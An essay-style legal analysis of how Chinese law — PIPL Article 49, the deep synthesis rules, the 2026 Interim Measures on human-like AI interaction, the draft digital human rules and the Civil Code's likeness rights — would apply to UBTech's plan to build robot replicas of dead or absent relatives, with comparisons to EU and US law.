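Article 49 of the Personal Information Protection Law lets close relatives view, copy, correct and delete a dead person's data if they do so for their own lawful and legitimate interests. A daughter could use it to ask a company for her mother's stored messages. The law does not settle whether building a replica is a legitimate interest, and the right to copy data may not include the right to let UBTech train a model on it.

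The article makes an exception where the dead person made other arrangements while alive. This is the clearest way in Chinese law for someone to refuse a copy in advance. But it limits what relatives can demand from whoever holds the data, and may not stop a daughter from using photographs of her mother that she already has. Her mother's messages would also contain the words and secrets of living friends, who keep their own rights to privacy.

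The *deep synthesis* rules cover online services that generate or alter faces, voices and other content. The final version took effect on 10 January 2023, according to DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022). A company that offers to edit faces or voices must prompt its users to tell the person concerned and get their separate consent, meaning consent to that specific use. The dead cannot be told or give consent, and the rules do not name a substitute. The rules apply to internet information services, including AI dubbing and virtual idols, according to 解, 任 and 周's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026). UBTech could dispute whether a robot that generates speech on its own chip is such a service.

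### The ban that moved from older people to children

The rules that most directly affect UBTech's plan come from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. On 27 December 2025 it published a draft, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）* (2025), on AI that imitates a human personality and interacts emotionally with users. Its Article 13 prohibited companies from simulating an older user's relatives or other people with a specific relationship to the user.

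The final text, the Interim Measures, does not contain that ban. The regulator and four other government bodies issued it on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July. The law firm City-Yuwa published a full Japanese translation (2026) that can be compared with the draft.

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final Measures, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Products or services for emotional interaction | Services for continuing emotional interaction |
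| Older users | No simulation of their relatives | Safety warnings, guidance and prompt help, with no ban on simulating relatives |
| Minors | Emotional companionship allowed if a guardian agrees | No virtual relatives or partners; other human-like services need a guardian's consent if the child is under 14 |
| A user who threatens suicide | A human takes over the conversation and the company contacts the user's guardian or emergency contact | The company intervenes and contacts the guardian or emergency contact |
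| Fines | None of its own | Up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 if someone's life or health is harmed |

The draft would have blocked much of UBTech's plan, because Cheng's list of recipients includes empty-nest seniors and many parents who have lost their only child are also old. The final Measures instead encourage companies to expand AI companionship for older people.

For children, the change went the other way, and the final Measures ban virtual relatives for minors. This affects the children on UBTech's list of recipients, because a robot with an absent father's face and voice is hard to describe as anything else. The father's consent would not make it lawful, because the Measures let guardians approve only other kinds of human-like service. *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (Sixth Tone, 2026) calls these the country's first regulations on AI companions, so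 UBTech had no earlier ones to follow. But the final text had been public for more than 11 weeks when the company announced its programme.

### Do the Measures reach a robot?

The Measures do not mention robots. The draft covered "products or services" while the final version covers only services, so UBTech could argue that it sells a machine rather than a service. This argument seems weak because the U1's main function is continuing emotional conversation, and Article 2 explicitly includes interaction by voice. The article does not require a screen or an internet connection, so the Measures could apply wherever the U1 processes its data.

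段, 王 and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, reach a similar view in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*. They give the example of an elder-care robot with a lifelike face, which raises issues of emotional interaction, identity and physical safety at once. They advise companies to expect several sets of rules to apply together. Their typical case of a machine with emotional AI is a child's companion toy.

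*人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) criticises the Measures for defining terms loosely and leaving it unclear which companies must comply. The company that supplies a U1's language model, for example, might not be the one that sells the robot. Until a regulator or court decides a case about a robot, it is only possible to say how the Measures probably apply to the U1.

### Rules against dependence

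Article 8 of the Measures forbids companies from pleasing users so excessively that the users become emotionally dependent or addicted and their real relationships suffer. On a strict reading, a regulator would have to show both the dependence and the damage to relationships. The damage could be hard to show for a widow who saw few people before the robot came. Article 10 is easier to apply to UBTech's plans, because it forbids a company's service from having the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users psychologically or encouraging addiction.

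Other duties would affect how a replica behaves from day to day:

- The company must make clear to users that they are dealing with AI, and remind them prominently if they seem too dependent.
- After every two hours of continuous use, the service must remind the user of the time.
- When a user asks to stop, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation.
- The company may not use sensitive personal information from conversations to train its models without the user's separate consent.

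The U1 would give one or two time reminders at most before its battery ran out. The Measures allow a service to give these reminders in a pop-up window or in conversation. A robot would presumably speak them, so a daughter might hear her dead mother's voice tell her that she has been talking to an AI for two hours. A replica that answered "goodnight" with "don't leave me yet" would risk breaking the rule on ending a conversation.

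UBTech would also have to assess the safety of a new human-like function and report to the provincial internet regulator. Adding such a function is enough to trigger this duty, even for a programme with only 100 users.

The fines are small for a company of UBTech's size. The ordinary maximum of 100,000 yuan is less than the price of the cheapest U1. Regulators can also order a company to suspend its service, which would be a much stronger penalty. A suspension would also hurt the families, since their replicas might stop talking. The Measures require a company to announce that it is ending a service, in advance if possible, but they don't require it to keep existing robots running.

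All of these duties concern the user. The person whose face the robot copies is protected only by general clauses, such as the bans on infringing other people's rights and on using unlawfully obtained training data.

### Digital humans and humanoid robots

The internet regulator's second set of rules, a draft on "digital virtual humans", deals more directly with whose identity an AI uses. The regulator published the draft on 3 April 2026 and took comments until 6 May. Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026) lists the end of the consultation as the latest step, and the regulator does not appear to have issued a final text.

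According to 黄's *数字虚拟人新规解读和对零售行业的主要影响及合规建议*, Article 7 of the draft requires a person's separate consent before anyone uses their sensitive data, such as facial features, to model a digital human. Article 13 requires a visible "digital human" label as long as the figure is on display. 段 and colleagues explain that someone who withdraws consent can have their digital double deregistered, and that the draft also regulates the use of dead people's identities.

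But the draft defines a digital human as a virtual image "that exists in a non-physical world", as translated in CTILS's *Analysis of China’s Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026). This definition excludes a physical robot, though it might cover the digital head that UBTech builds before it makes the mould. If so, the strictest rules on identity would apply to a computer file but not to the finished robot. The regulator could fix this by adding physical likenesses to the final text.

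China's industry ministry has issued a framework of technical standards for humanoid robots, but it is not a law about whom a company may copy. 段 and colleagues describe the framework as mainly a response to physical dangers, such as collisions and failed emergency stops, although it also covers ethics.

Ethics review may matter more. The law firm Latham & Watkins explains that measures issued in March 2026 require expert review of certain high-risk AI work that affects people's behaviour, emotions or health. 段 and colleagues think companion robots may fall into this category. If so, UBTech would need a review by outside experts chosen by the authorities as well as approval from its own ethics committee. A company can skip the expert review if another official approval has already covered the ethics.

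### Parents who copy their dead only child

Suppose a couple in their sixties want a replica of their son, who died at 30 without a wife or children. They are the only people who can sue over his likeness under Article 994, and they both want the robot. His grandparents and cousins could not sue under that article while either parent was alive. This is legally the safest likely use of UBTech's robot because no one else is entitled to object, though the parents have no clear power to consent.

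Making a replica of a dead son is legally riskier if his parents disagree. A divorced father, for example, could sue if only the mother wanted it. If the son had married, his widow could sue too, and she might hate the thought of a replica of him in her mother-in-law's flat.

The case would be more complicated still if the son had left a six-year-old daughter who now lives with her grandparents. She has her own claim under Article 994, but a guardian would have to bring it for her, and her guardians may be the people who ordered the robot. The Measures also forbid UBTech to provide her with a virtual father. The company must identify users who are minors, so the robot would need to recognise her and stop acting as her father when she spoke to it. The Measures do not specify what should happen when a child merely lives in the same home and watches her grandmother talk to it.

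The son's own wishes count for little. If he left a note refusing any use of his data, his parents could not rely on Article 49 to get his messages from a phone company. But Article 994 does not mention such a note, and the parents ignoring his refusal would also be the people best placed to enforce it.

### An older woman given a copy of her absent son

The son is alive, so UBTech would need his consent to use his face and voice. Facial and voice data that identify him count as sensitive personal information, which requires his separate consent. His mother, wife and sister cannot give it for him.

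He can later withdraw consent under the Personal Information Protection Law, and Article 1022 of the Civil Code lets either side end a licence with no fixed term after reasonable notice. If the licence has a fixed term, he needs a good reason to end it early and may owe compensation. None of these rules specifies what UBTech must do with a silicone face that already exists.

His mother has to agree as well. The Measures require a service agreement with the user, who must give details such as her age and an emergency contact. Her son would be the natural choice. If she became extremely distressed because he never visited, the robot would have to calm her and encourage her to seek help. UBTech would have to call him only in more serious cases, such as a clear risk of suicide or a major financial loss.

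UBTech would also have to make clear to her that she is talking to an AI. This would rule out a plan like Yang's to have an avatar pose as his dead uncle. The Measures do not settle whether repeating the reminder is enough for a woman who has dementia and forgets it each time.

The son has limited control over what his copy tells her. Under the Opinions, he could take legal action if it made false statements that damaged his reputation. But a promise the robot made in his voice could disappoint her without damaging his reputation in any way a court would recognise. A contract could protect him better, for example by requiring UBTech to stop the robot from making promises on his behalf.

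If he dies first, his mother, wife and children could all sue under Article 994. The Code is also unclear about whether the permission he gave while alive would still bind them, so UBTech should ask him to put his wishes in writing.

### A buyer who wants a copy of a former partner

It is unlawful for a man to order a U1 with the face and voice of a woman who left him if she has not agreed. Article 1020 of the Civil Code lets people make limited use of already published pictures without consent, for purposes such as private study or enjoying art, but a talking, life-size copy goes far beyond such use.

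The buyer might ask for a robot that only happens to look like her. Chinese courts have been unsympathetic to this kind of argument. 人民日报 describes a case in which an actor sued over a short drama whose AI-generated character closely resembled him. The judges rejected "technical coincidence" as an excuse and ordered the defendants to apologise and pay damages.

UBTech could be liable as well as the buyer. *虚拟数字人系列之二*, by 何, 宋 and colleagues, mentions a model case about "AI companion" software that the Supreme People's Court published in April 2022. Users of a phone app had created companions with a well-known man's name and photographs. The court held the company responsible because its app's design had encouraged this. UBTech would be even more closely involved, since its own staff would have to make the face.

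The woman could ask a court for an injunction before a full trial if delay would cause damage that is hard to repair. 中国青年报's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026) reports that judges can issue such orders against AI companies as well as users. Her main problem would be learning that the robot exists, since a robot in a private flat might stay secret for years, whereas a fake video usually spreads online. Besides the buyer, only UBTech is certain to know about it, so the most effective protection would be for the company to contact the person in the photographs before making a mould.

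If she had agreed to the replica while they were together, and the licence was open-ended, she could end it after they separated. If she had died, the right to permit a replica would not pass to him. Her parents, children or husband could sue him, but he would have no standing of his own as a former partner.

### If UBTech sold the U1 in Europe or the United States

The European Union's main data protection law, the GDPR, does not cover the dead, but member states can make their own rules. Denmark extends its protection for ten years after death, and Italy lets relatives exercise some of a dead person's data rights for family reasons. UBTech would therefore face different rules for the same replica in different countries. To copy a living son, it would need a lawful basis to process his face and voice, which in practice would probably mean his consent.

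Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, and to tell them if a system reads their emotions. The Act also classes emotion recognition as high-risk, so UBTech would have to document and test a feature for which it has published only an accuracy figure. The Act does not specifically ban virtual relatives for children, but it does prohibit systems that exploit people's age or disability in ways likely to cause them significant harm. Penalties in the EU can be much larger than in China. 段 and colleagues note that Italy's data protection authority fined the companion app Replika 5 million euros, roughly 200 times the highest fine under the Chinese Measures.

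California and New York protect the identities of some dead people for much longer, 70 years after death in California and 40 in New York. Both states treat these identities largely as commercial property, and mainly protect people whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value. UBTech would need permission from a film star's heirs to sell a robot of him, but a retired nurse's family would usually have no such right. These laws would therefore do little to stop the nurse's daughter from ordering a replica that her brother opposed.

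Both states also regulate AI companions. California's law, SB 243, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind known minors every three hours to take a break. New York requires operators to remind all users at least every three hours that the companion is not human. California exempts some simple voice assistants, but a U1 would probably not qualify because it is meant to build a lasting relationship.

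The biggest difference for UBTech would concern children. Neither state's companion law bans virtual relatives outright, so the company could perhaps give a child in Los Angeles a replica of an absent father, which it could not lawfully do in Shenzhen.
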